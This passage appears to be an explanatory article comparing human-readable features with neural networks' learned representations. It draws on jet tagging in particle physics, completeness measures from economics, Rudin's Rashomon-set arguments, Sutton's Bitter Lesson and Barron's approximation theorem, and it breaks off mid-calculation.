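# Can human-readable features match the accuracy of neural networks?

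## What is being compared and how the gap is measured

A neural network is a computer program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers on examples until its outputs come close to the right answers. Given a photograph, a sentence or the record of a particle collision, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called its learned representation of the input, and bases its output on them. Training shapes these numbers without a designer deciding what each one stands for, and people usually cannot name them. A human-readable feature describes the same input with a quantity people can name, such as the length of the sentence or the mass of the particle. A person can state the rule for computing it and relate the result to something they already know. Features of this kind that people choose before training are also called hand-designed.

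To build a spam filter, a programmer might count the links in each email, check whether the sender is in the address book, and measure the share of words in capitals. These three numbers are hand-designed features. A neural network can instead read the characters of the message, the low-level input, and compute several hundred numbers of its own from them. One might rise for messages about unpaid parcels, and another for some mixture of spelling, tone and layout that English has no word for. If the network catches more spam than a model that uses the three hand-designed features, the performance gap is the difference between their scores on the same task and the same messages.

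### Readable inputs, readable rules, readable accounts

In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) note that "interpretable" has many meanings. They distinguish algorithms whose decisions people can follow directly from black boxes that need extra tools afterwards. A slightly finer division helps when the question is accuracy.

A spam filter might block every message that comes from an unknown sender and has more than three links. Both its inputs and its rule for combining them are readable. If the programmer feeds the same inputs to a large neural network, they stay readable, but nobody can say in a sentence how the network combines them. The programmer could also train a network on the raw text, study it after training, and report that it reacts strongly to requests for bank details. This account is readable, although the network's inputs and rule are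 not. Producing it doesn't reduce accuracy, because the network stays the same, but it may be wrong or incomplete. Restricting the inputs or the rule to readable ones can reduce accuracy, and most of the dispute is about how much.

Readability can limit accuracy by restricting a model's rule or its inputs, and fields differ in which restriction matters. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how economists guarantee a readable rule by searching only among rules with a structure fixed in advance. For example, a classic model of how people value a lottery has a single adjustable number, which measures the person's attitude to risk. A lottery is a list of prizes and probabilities, so the inputs are already readable, and a neural network receives the same list. Any gap in accuracy between the two must therefore come from the rule. With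 a photograph, however, the low-level input is a grid of pixel values that mean little individually, so somebody has to choose readable features before building a readable model, and that choice can go wrong.

### Jets and the quantities physicists compute from them

Particle physicists have made the comparison most carefully, mainly on objects called jets. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons fly out, but they cannot travel alone for long. Each radiates more quarks and gluons, and the cascade ends as a jet, a narrow spray of sometimes hundreds of ordinary particles. Detectors record the particles' tracks and energy deposits, and a clustering algorithm combines these into a single object with a definite energy and momentum (*Searching for New Physics with the Large Hadron Collider*, 2025).

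Physicists want to know what started a jet because some origins are rare and interesting. A top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, decays almost at once into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson often decays into two more quarks. If the top quark is fast enough, all three quarks end up in one jet. Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers*, put the threshold at a transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) of about 430 GeV for jets of a common size. They simulated a search for a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into top quarks. The background, mainly jets from light quarks and gluons, is roughly 22,000 times as common as the signal for the lightest version of the particle they considered, and roughly 800,000 times as common for the heaviest. Such a search depends on a good jet tagger, a classifier that identifies which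 kind of particle started a jet.

A tagger's low-level input is the list of particles in the jet, or a picture of where their energy landed. Physicists call hand-designed summaries of that input high-level observables, and three of them recur.

Jet mass is the mass a single object would have if it carried the total energy and momentum of all the particles in the jet. It tends to be near 173 GeV for a jet that contains a whole top quark and near 80 GeV for one that contains a W boson.

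N-subjettiness measures how well a jet splits into N smaller sprays. Thaler and Van Tilburg (2010), in *Identifying Boosted Objects with N-subjettiness*, introduced it with the formula

$$\tau_N = \frac{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,\min\{\Delta R_{1,k},\dots,\Delta R_{N,k}\}}{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,R_0}.$$

The N-subjettiness $\tau_N$ is the average angular distance $\Delta R$ from each particle $k$ in a jet to the nearest of N chosen directions, weighted by the particle's transverse momentum $p_{T,k}$ and divided by the jet radius $R_0$. A value near zero means that N directions describe the jet well. A single $\tau_N$ separates top-quark jets from ordinary jets poorly, because an ordinary jet can also be compact. The ratio $\tau_3/\tau_2$ works better because it is small when three directions fit the jet much better than two, as they do for a top quark.

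Particle count is the number of particles in a jet. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so their jets contain more particles on average. *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026) reports that this count increasingly dominates the discrimination between the two as the jet's momentum rises.

Theorists also ask whether an observable is infrared and collinear (IRC) safe. *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider* (Larkoski, Moult and Nachman, 2017) gives the usual condition, that the observable must be "insensitive to infinitesimally soft or exactly collinear emissions". Its value must stay the same if a particle of vanishing energy is added, or if one particle splits into two that travel in exactly the same direction. The condition comes from the theory of the strong force, where the separate terms for such emissions are infinite. The infinities cancel only if the calculation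 sums over all the jets that differ only by these emissions, a result that *Flavoured jet algorithms* (2025) traces to the Kinoshita–Lee–Nauenberg theorem. If an observable has different values for those jets, the infinities don't cancel and the standard calculation gives no finite answer.

Jet mass and N-subjettiness are IRC-safe. In N-subjettiness, each particle contributes in proportion to its momentum, so if a particle splits into two halves that travel together, their total contribution is the same as the original particle's. Particle count is IRC-unsafe because every such split adds one. It is easy to understand, but theorists can't calculate it in the standard way, so a human-readable feature isn't necessarily a calculable one. According to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the $Z$+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), ATLAS and CMS, the collider's two large general-purpose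 experiments, nevertheless both now use IRC-unsafe information in their taggers.

The same distinctions apply to jets. Thaler and Van Tilburg tagged top quarks by keeping jets with a mass between 145 and 205 GeV and a $\tau_3/\tau_2$ below some threshold, and they could keep 30% of top jets while letting through 1% of ordinary ones. Both the inputs and the rule are readable. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, trained a neural network on six standard observables to pick out W bosons, so the inputs are readable but the rule is not. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) describes how most jet tagging now uses deep networks that do not rely on a fixed set of observables. Neither the inputs nor the rule is readable in these networks.

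### Accuracy, AUC, rejection and the ceiling

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. It is a sensible score when the classes are about equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If one email in a hundred is spam, a filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate but catches no spam.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Physicists call the share of wanted cases above the threshold the signal efficiency. The share of unwanted cases above it is the false-positive rate. Moving the threshold from strict to lax trades one against the other and traces out a curve, the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, has a second reading that is easier to hold on to: it is the chance that a randomly picked positive case scores higher than a randomly picked negative one. For a classifier $f$, Faucett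 and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{AUC}[f] = \int dx\,dx'\;p_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)\,p_{\mathrm{bkg}}(x')\,\Theta\big(f(x)-f(x')\big),$$

where $x$ is a signal case, $x'$ is a background case, $p_{\mathrm{sig}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{bkg}}$ are the probabilities of meeting them, and $\Theta$ is 1 if the signal case scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

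AUC averages over all thresholds, including those too lax for rare-particle searches. Physicists therefore also report background rejection, which *Jet Constituents for Deep Neural Network Based Top Quark Tagging* (2017) defines as the inverse of the false-positive rate at a given signal efficiency. A rejection of 1,000 at 30% signal efficiency means that a threshold that keeps 30% of top jets also lets through one in 1,000 background jets.

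These scores can rank the same two models differently. *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019) compared many taggers on one set of simulated jets. A linear classifier on 995 energy flow polynomials (a systematic family of jet observables) tied with P-CNN, a deep network that takes the list of particles as input, at an AUC of 0.980. The linear classifier had slightly higher accuracy, 0.932 against 0.930. But at 30% signal efficiency its background rejection was 384 and P-CNN's was 732, so the linear classifier let through nearly twice as much background.

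Kumari and Sarkar found the same effect in their simulated search. Their seven taggers had similar average AUCs, between 0.887 and 0.928. Kumari and Sarkar then computed discovery significance, which is roughly the number of signal jets that survive the threshold divided by the square root of the number of background jets that survive it. The best tagger's significance was 1.3 times that of the weakest when the threshold removed 90% of the background, and 3.3 times when it removed 99.9%.

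All of these scores have a ceiling. For an input $x$ and two classes A and B, the likelihood ratio $p(x|A)/p(x|B)$ is how much more probable the input is under A than under B. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that ranking cases by this ratio is optimal. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) state the result for jets, that no other observable can have a lower false-positive rate at the same true-positive rate. Accepting a given kind of input as A adds its probability under A to the true-positive rate and its probability under B to the false-positive rate. Accepting the inputs with the highest ratio first therefore gives the highest true-positive rate for a fixed false-positive rate.

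The ceiling depends on the input, though. The three counts in the email filter have their own likelihood ratio, and so their own ceiling. Because the counts can be computed from the full text, the best classifier on the counts can never beat the best classifier on the text. The difference between the two ceilings is the performance lost by using only the counts for this task. For real jets, nobody can write down the likelihood ratio, so a strong network on low-level input usually stands in for it. That network may also fall short of the ceiling, and Geuskens and colleagues tested this possibility on synthetic jets with a likelihood ratio they could compute.

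### Completeness, and how large a gap looks

A raw score says little without knowledge of what was possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a stock moves up or down and a dismal failure at predicting the motion of the Earth. They propose to report the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers:

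$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of baseline} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of baseline} - \text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

The baseline is some naive rule, such as guessing at random. One case uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The baseline there, predicting each lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model with four adjustable numbers in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. Even a lookup table that predicted the mean training answer for each lottery had an error of 65.58, because people disagree about the same lottery. Prospect theory achieves 95% of the lookup table's improvement over the baseline, so it is called 95% complete on these data. An older model, expected utility,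 is 11% complete.

A lookup table requires many answers to each identical question. Photographs and particle jets almost never repeat, so researchers can instead use a flexible learning algorithm to approximate the best achievable predictor, as Liang describes. If the algorithm falls short of that predictor, they will overestimate the readable model's completeness.

An invented example shows what the measure does and does not capture. Suppose guessing gets 50% of cases right, a readable model 80% and a network 90%, and treat the network as the best achievable. The readable model has made 30 of the 40 possible points of improvement, so its completeness is 75%. It also makes 20 mistakes in every hundred cases where the network makes 10. Both descriptions are correct, and "three quarters of the way there" sounds a good deal better than "twice as many errors". Changing the numbers pulls the two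 apart:

| Baseline | Readable model | Network | Completeness | Errors, readable model relative to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 75% | 2 times |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 2 times |
| 50% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 2 times |

In the middle row, only the baseline has changed, as it would if 70% of the cases belonged to one class and the naive rule always guessed that class. The models are as accurate as in the top row, but completeness is a third lower. In the bottom row, the readable model is almost complete but still errs twice as often as the neural network. Completeness measures how much of the pattern the features catch, but the number of mistakes is more useful when each mistake has serious consequences, as in a hospital.

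Completeness also varies with the data. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games on several sets of games. It was about 68% complete on one large set and 97% complete on games in which one move was clearly the best against an opponent choosing at random. Completeness also depends on fitting, since the measure uses the version of a theory that best fits the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead scored theories using parameter values from earlier literature, without refitting them to the new sample. Prospect theory kept about two thirds of its fitted completeness, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%.

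### Where a gap comes from

A readable model can be less accurate than a network because its features omit information that the task needs. For instance, the number of links in an email does not show where the links lead. The model may also be too weak to use the information its features contain, or it may have been trained on too few examples or with a fitting procedure that stopped too early. These problems need different remedies. Liang observes that if a model's error is well above the lowest achievable with its inputs, it makes sense to look for a better rule on the same inputs, while a model already close to that error can improve only with new variables.

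The basic test is to feed the readable features into a strong network. If this closes the gap, the old combining model was too weak, but if the gap remains despite plentiful data, the features are missing something. Faucett and colleagues ran this test with W bosons. Earlier work had combined the six observables using boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions, and they had performed slightly worse than a network that used jet images. When Faucett and colleagues replaced the trees with a neural network, the observables reached an AUC of 0.9504 and the image network 0.9531, with an uncertainty of about 0.0003 on the difference. The gap remained even with a stronger combiner, which suggests that the observables lack some useful information.

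Fudenberg and colleagues separated the two causes more clearly, on a task where they could compute the ceiling for each set of features. They asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two published theories took the order of earlier flips into account and was 14% complete. A lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59% complete. The best possible rule based on a single readable number therefore captured about four times as much of the pattern as the theory did, so the theory fell short mostly because of its rule. The remaining 41% comes from information that the head count discards.

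Another test works in the opposite direction, by adding the low-level input to the readable features and seeing whether the score rises. *Hunting the Unseen* (2026) did this for semi-visible jets, hypothetical jets that lose part of their energy to particles no detector can see. A network using 15 high-level observables had an AUC of 0.9653. Combined with a second network that read the tree of splittings inside the jet, it reached 0.9872, so the tree held information that the observables lacked. The observables also added information, including facts about the whole collision such as the missing momentum, and the network that used only them scored slightly higher than the one that read only the tree.

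Researchers check for a shortage of data by retraining on samples of different sizes to see whether the score still improves with more data. Geuskens and colleagues trained one tagger on samples ranging from 100 to 10 million jets of each class and saw only limited improvement from the last tenfold increase. The lottery data pass the same check, since the lookup table's error was 65.68 with 70% of the answers and 65.58 with all of them. Where data are scarce, a model with few adjustable numbers may well beat a flexible one, which reverses the sign of the gap.

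Published comparisons often change several things at once. In *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025), CMS physicists compared taggers for jets that contain a pair of bottom quarks. They credited the neural networks' lead over an older method both to the low-level inputs and to the networks' ability to process them, without separating the two. The weakest tagger in Kumari and Sarkar's comparison, a set of boosted decision trees on 19 readable observables, had an AUC of 0.9722 on the benchmark jets, compared with 0.9959 for the best transformer, a type of deep network. But the 19 observables include neither jet mass nor $\tau_3/\tau_2$, the two quantities in Thaler and Van Tilburg's original rule, and Kumari and Sarkar say a fuller set could do better. The transformers also received each particle's type and its track's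 displacement from the collision point, which none of the 19 observables uses. The gap of 0.024 therefore combines the effects of a limited feature set, a different model and extra raw information, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

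## The view that well-chosen readable features can match a network

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that a model people can follow must be less accurate than one they can't, an assumption many researchers make. She was writing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) about parole, loans and medical care, where a mistake can ruin a life and people need to be able to check a model's reasoning.

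Despite the word "myth", Rudin's claim covers only "structured data with meaningful features", which in practice means tables whose columns already stand for something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Rudin writes that when such data is well prepared, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs turned into a probability) or a short list of if-then rules. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy.

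Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed version of the data. But engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the records. Correcting the errors improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones. The gain came from the corrected data, though, which a black box could also have used.

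Some particle physicists take a similar view of jets, whose low-level input is much harder to read than a table. Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri (2023), in *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets*, write that if physicists could design observables that capture everything important for tagging, a tagger built on them would perform well "in principle". They listed the properties that set a top-quark jet apart, such as its three prongs, and chose observables, including energy correlations and particle counts, to capture each one. Their tagger came close to a leading transformer's accuracy. Small neural networks combine these observables, so only the inputs are readable, whereas Rudin wants the rule to be readable too.

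### Why existence is not enough

Every observable is a function of the low-level input, and so is a network's output, so it is trivially true that some set of features must match the network. The likelihood ratio is also computed from the input, and ranking by it is optimal, so a single feature always suffices. Even someone who doesn't know the likelihood ratio could call the network's output a feature and match the network exactly, without understanding it any better.

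Listing the brightness of every pixel is an equally empty solution at the other extreme. Anyone can explain what one pixel's brightness is, and the full list contains everything in the photograph. For jets, a more useful counterpart is the set of energy flow polynomials, which Faucett and colleagues describe as a complete basis for IRC-safe observables. A long enough list of them can express any such observable, but completeness doesn't guarantee that a short list will be enough.

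The view is therefore nontrivial only if the features are few and people understand them. Mathematics alone can't show that people understand them, because what counts as understandable depends on the subject. Faucett and colleagues search a large family of observables by computer, but they know of no way to automate the choice of that family, which people have to make from their knowledge of physics.

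### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a more specific reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that for many datasets, many different models have nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the loss (for instance, the error rate) of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

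$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the set.

The argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models starts with a class of complex models, such as deep decision trees, and a smaller class of simple ones inside it, such as shallow trees. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a small distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much their outputs differ. If we pick good complex models that are at least $2\delta$ apart and draw a ball of radius $\delta$ around each, every ball contains a simple model. If the balls fit inside the Rashomon set, these simple models are good too, and there are at least as many of them as balls.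 A larger set has room for more balls. The loss also has to change smoothly, because otherwise models with similar outputs could have very different losses.

A simple class is more likely to contain a good model when good models are more common. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a class of 100,000 models and drawing the simple class from it at random. If 1% of the models are good, 526 draws have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance takes 5,156 draws. The researchers acknowledge that nobody really picks a simple class at random. People pick one because they can read it, and its members may all be far from the good models.

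### Why noise makes simple models competitive

Noise here means that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps by which this noise leads to simpler models.

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a random process flips each label with probability $\rho$, a model with error rate $e$ ends up with error rate $\rho + (1-2\rho)e$. For $e = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.20$, the new error rate is 0.26. The variance of the loss, $e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
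2. Scores on the training data then become a worse guide to scores on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and they switch to simpler models. In the experiments, the best tree depth fell as the researchers added noise.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. The researchers observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. With a larger share of good models, the ball argument suggests that an even simpler good model may exist.

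Noise also has a more direct effect. By the formula in the first step, it multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by $1-2\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, a model that was two percentage points worse than the best becomes one point worse, so it enters the Rashomon set for $\theta = 0.01$. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

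The simple model is no better at finding the pattern after the flips. If a naive rule has an error rate of 50%, it still has 50% after the flips, and the gaps in error rate between it and the other two models shrink by the same factor as the gap between those two. The simple model's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement it delivers, therefore stays the same. So a small gap in accuracy on noisy data can hide a large gap in how much of the pattern each model captures. With limited data, however, the simple model can gain a real advantage because a complex one may fit the noise.

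Some of the Rashomon effect can also disappear as methods improve. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes between randomness that more data can't remove and the difficulty of learning a pattern from finite data, which better data and algorithms can reduce.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a complicated function produces the labels without noise and the Rashomon set can be extremely small. A trained network is such a function, so anyone who tries to reproduce its outputs with a simple model should expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, even if a simple model could predict the real, noisy outcomes as well as the network does. Large Rashomon sets can also occur when labels have little noise. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the labels are reliable, but the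 classes are so far apart that almost any method works.

### What the Rashomon argument does not prove

The argument makes simple, accurate models plausible but does not guarantee them for a particular dataset. One version of the theorem depends on how models would perform on all possible data, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking indirectly, by seeing whether several very different algorithms score about the same. Their 2023 paper acknowledges that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

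In the random-draw theorem, the "simple" class is the one with fewer models, and those models may not be readable. A weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values is simple by most mathematical standards, yet no one could explain what it responds to.

A simple, accurate model may exist and still be hard to find. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity, but *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) replies that he was probably judging simplicity by linear models and by CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds decision trees by rules of thumb. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so it can show a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model can't, and people can still read every curve. Newer algorithms also search for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time. On a set of credit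 records, one of them took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven endpoints that was about as accurate as the black boxes. The reply is convincing on this limited point, because a poor result from CART is weak evidence of what the best small tree could do.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, stresses that equally accurate models can process the data in substantially different ways. In the credit data, boosted trees relied most on an outside risk estimate, while logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit that people had used. A readable model can thus replace a network without revealing what the network learned.

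### Why a constrained model varies less

The physicists add an argument from statistics. When a model's error is the squared difference between its prediction and the truth, its expected size has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many training runs, for example because the model can't express the true pattern. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample or run to the next. A model restricted to a few chosen features can learn fewer patterns, so it tends to have higher bias and lower variance.

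Furuichi and colleagues measured the variation by training their model and the Particle Transformer, a leading jet tagger, on ten resampled versions of the same data. They did this twice for the transformer. The benefit depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Spread in AUC, readable observables | Spread in AUC, Particle Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Top jets against ordinary jets, Pythia simulator | 0.0006 | 0.0005 and 0.001 |
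| Top jets against ordinary jets, Herwig simulator | 0.0005 | 0.0009 and 0.0008 |
| Pythia's ordinary jets against Herwig's | 0.0006 | 0.004 and 0.004 |
| Pythia's top jets against Herwig's | 0.001 | 0.006 and 0.007 |

The spread is the standard deviation over the ten trainings. The readable model was much more consistent across trainings at telling the two simulators apart, but its advantage in consistency was small or unclear at finding top quarks. Its average AUC was slightly lower on three of the four tasks. Furuichi and colleagues conclude that the transformer needs more data to reach the same precision. More data generally reduces variance but can't remove the bias of a model that lacks the right features, so this argument for readable models is strongest when data are scarce.

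The benefit comes from the constraint, whether or not people can read the features. A network can be constrained too. Furuichi and colleagues note that the most advanced taggers of the time, including the Particle Transformer, had physics knowledge built into their structure but still took the particles themselves as input.

### When the inputs mean nothing by themselves

The Rashomon argument compares simple and complex rules on the same inputs. When those inputs are columns in a table, such as "number of previous arrests", someone has already chosen what to record, and neither rule can use the information lost in that choice. The argument can therefore show that a simple rule uses the columns well, but not that the columns contain everything a network could have found in the original records.

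The argument is much weaker for pixels. If a chair moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel value may change although the picture still shows a chair, so a short rule about a few pixels can't keep identifying it. The ball argument's first assumption, that simple models are close to the good ones, therefore fails. Rudin accepts that using only a few pixels makes no sense as a form of interpretability.

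In the 2025 paper, Rudin instead separates problems by how noisy they are. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so its label isn't random, and complex networks dominate such problems. The paper puts language in the same group, which is doubtful. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, and the same opening words can continue in many ways. Neural networks therefore dominate a task that is noisy by Rudin's own definition.

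Jets are another case that is hard to explain if noise determines where readable features can match a network. A W boson and a gluon can produce jets that look the same, so the input doesn't determine the label. Even so, the six standard observables in the W-boson test by Faucett and colleagues performed slightly worse than the image network. Whether the inputs already carry the relevant meaning explains these cases better than noise does.

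For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to those of a known sparrow, then add up the similarities to decide. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can inspect the matched parts and follow the final sum, but training determines both the typical parts and the measure of similarity, so the readable step still depends on a learned representation.

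## The view that learned representations are of a different kind

Supporters of the opposing view argue that many tasks will always need learned representations, as Rudin's bird-matching networks do. They hold that a network represents its input in terms that differ in kind from people's, so no list of readable features can fully replace those terms. They cite the history of the field, a theorem about approximation, the possibility of computing something without representing it, and differences between what networks and people do.

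### The record of hand-designed systems

In a 2001 essay, Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." The evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. A forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. These are some of the error rates on new cases:

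| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. Both models used the same variables, so the gap in accuracy comes entirely from the rule. CART built the single trees, so Rudin's objection to it applies. The table also partly supports Rudin's point about noise. The gap is smallest for diabetes, where even the forest gets a quarter of cases wrong, and large for letters and digits, whose labels are nearly certain. The glass data don't fit this pattern, but with only 214 samples, their high error rates may reflect a shortage of data more than noise.

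Breiman also objected to the long-standing advice that statisticians should replace a large number of variables with a few features that "contain most of the information". Every such reduction throws information away, Breiman argued, and he suggested adding thousands of functions of the variables instead. For example, Yali Amit and Donald Geman defined many thousands of small geometric features of handwritten numerals and averaged over 1,000 shallow trees built on them. Their error rate was 0.7%, close to the limit of human readers. Breiman had a similar success as a consultant, when he needed to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from the weights of their molecular fragments. He studied what chemists knew about the traces chlorine leaves, turned it into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and grew a decision tree that was 95% accurate. People designed the features in both cases, so these cases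 are evidence against using only a few features much more than against designing features by hand.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, known for work on learning by trial and error, argues from the history of AI that building human knowledge into a system always helps at first but later holds it back. General methods overtake such systems because they keep improving as computation gets cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once searched images for edges or tube-like shapes, or used hand-designed summaries of small patches, but modern networks have replaced all of these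 methods.

Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, as Sutton acknowledges, so its victory shows the value of computation rather than of learned representations. The speech and vision cases are closer to a comparison between learned representations and human-readable features.

Even in vision, networks still use human knowledge. Sutton grants that modern networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which helps a network recognise a chair wherever it appears. In *A Better Lesson*, written a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that people designed this structure, and that learning it from examples would make training take many orders of magnitude more computation. He adds that people also use their knowledge to choose the network and label the training data.

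Jets can be used to test whether built-in knowledge still helps as networks grow. *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) compares several transformers trained on 100 million simulated jets of ten types. A plain transformer reached an accuracy of 0.855. The Particle Transformer, which also receives four hand-designed quantities for each pair of particles, including the pair's mass and the angle between them, reached 0.861. A transformer with the symmetry of special relativity built in reached 0.866. Under this symmetry, the laws governing the particles are the same for observers who face different directions or move at different steady speeds.

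The plain transformer did not catch up over a roughly thousandfold range of sizes, though on Sutton's account it should as it grows. The fitted curves suggest that increasing size alone would never close the gap. The benefit of the symmetry depended on the task, however. All the networks were about equally good at identifying jets from bottom or charm quarks, because the useful information for that task is how far particle tracks lie from the collision point, and the symmetry does not help with that.

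Sutton may still be right when networks train on more data. Favaro and colleagues also compared networks that had trained on a large general set of jets before learning to tag top quarks. One network lacked the built-in relativistic symmetry, but it was about nine times as large as their best symmetric network and trained on ten times as many jets. It matched the symmetric network on accuracy and AUC. When the threshold kept 30% of top jets, its background rejection was 3,486, against 3,062 for the symmetric network.

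Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated collisions between solid objects. Rotating the whole scene should rotate the predicted outcome in the same way, and they compared a standard transformer with one that had this symmetry built in. The transformer with built-in symmetry made smaller errors, by about the same factor, at every training budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Counting operations somewhat overstates its advantage, because its software ran less efficiently. When data were scarce, the standard transformer could largely catch up by training for long enough on rotated and shifted copies of the scenes. Brehmer and colleagues also note that the developers of a prominent protein-folding model found no benefit in built-in symmetry and dropped it.

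Human knowledge can therefore remain useful even when computation increases greatly, but mostly in a form that does little to make networks readable. A symmetry specifies which differences a network should ignore, but training still determines what the network computes from the rest. The Particle Transformer's four pair quantities are readable, but they feed into a network with about two million learned parameters. The historical evidence supports the claim that models built only on hand-designed features have lost in several fields, but it doesn't show that nobody could describe what the winning models compute.

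### Barron's theorem

A theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron gives a mathematical reason why learned features might win. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considers a network that computes

$$f_n(x) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\,\sigma(a_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. Each of the $n$ units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the curve. Training can adjust the weights $a_k$ and $b_k$ inside each unit, so it can choose the features as well as the weights $c_k$ that combine them.

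The theorem applies to target functions that don't vary too wildly. Any such function $f$ is a sum of waves, and $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$. The condition is that

$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

must be finite. Fast waves count for more in this sum, so a function with many rapid wiggles has a large $C_f$. For any function that meets the condition, and inputs within a bounded region, some network with $n$ units has an average squared error of order $C_f^2/n$. The number of inputs does not appear in the rate.

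The worst-case error is much larger for features fixed in advance. Suppose someone picks $n$ functions before seeing the target and can then adjust only their weights in a sum. For any choice of functions, some target with the same limit on $C_f$ leaves a squared error of at least order $n^{-2/d}$.

With 100 inputs and a desired squared error of 0.01, the two rates give, ignoring constants,

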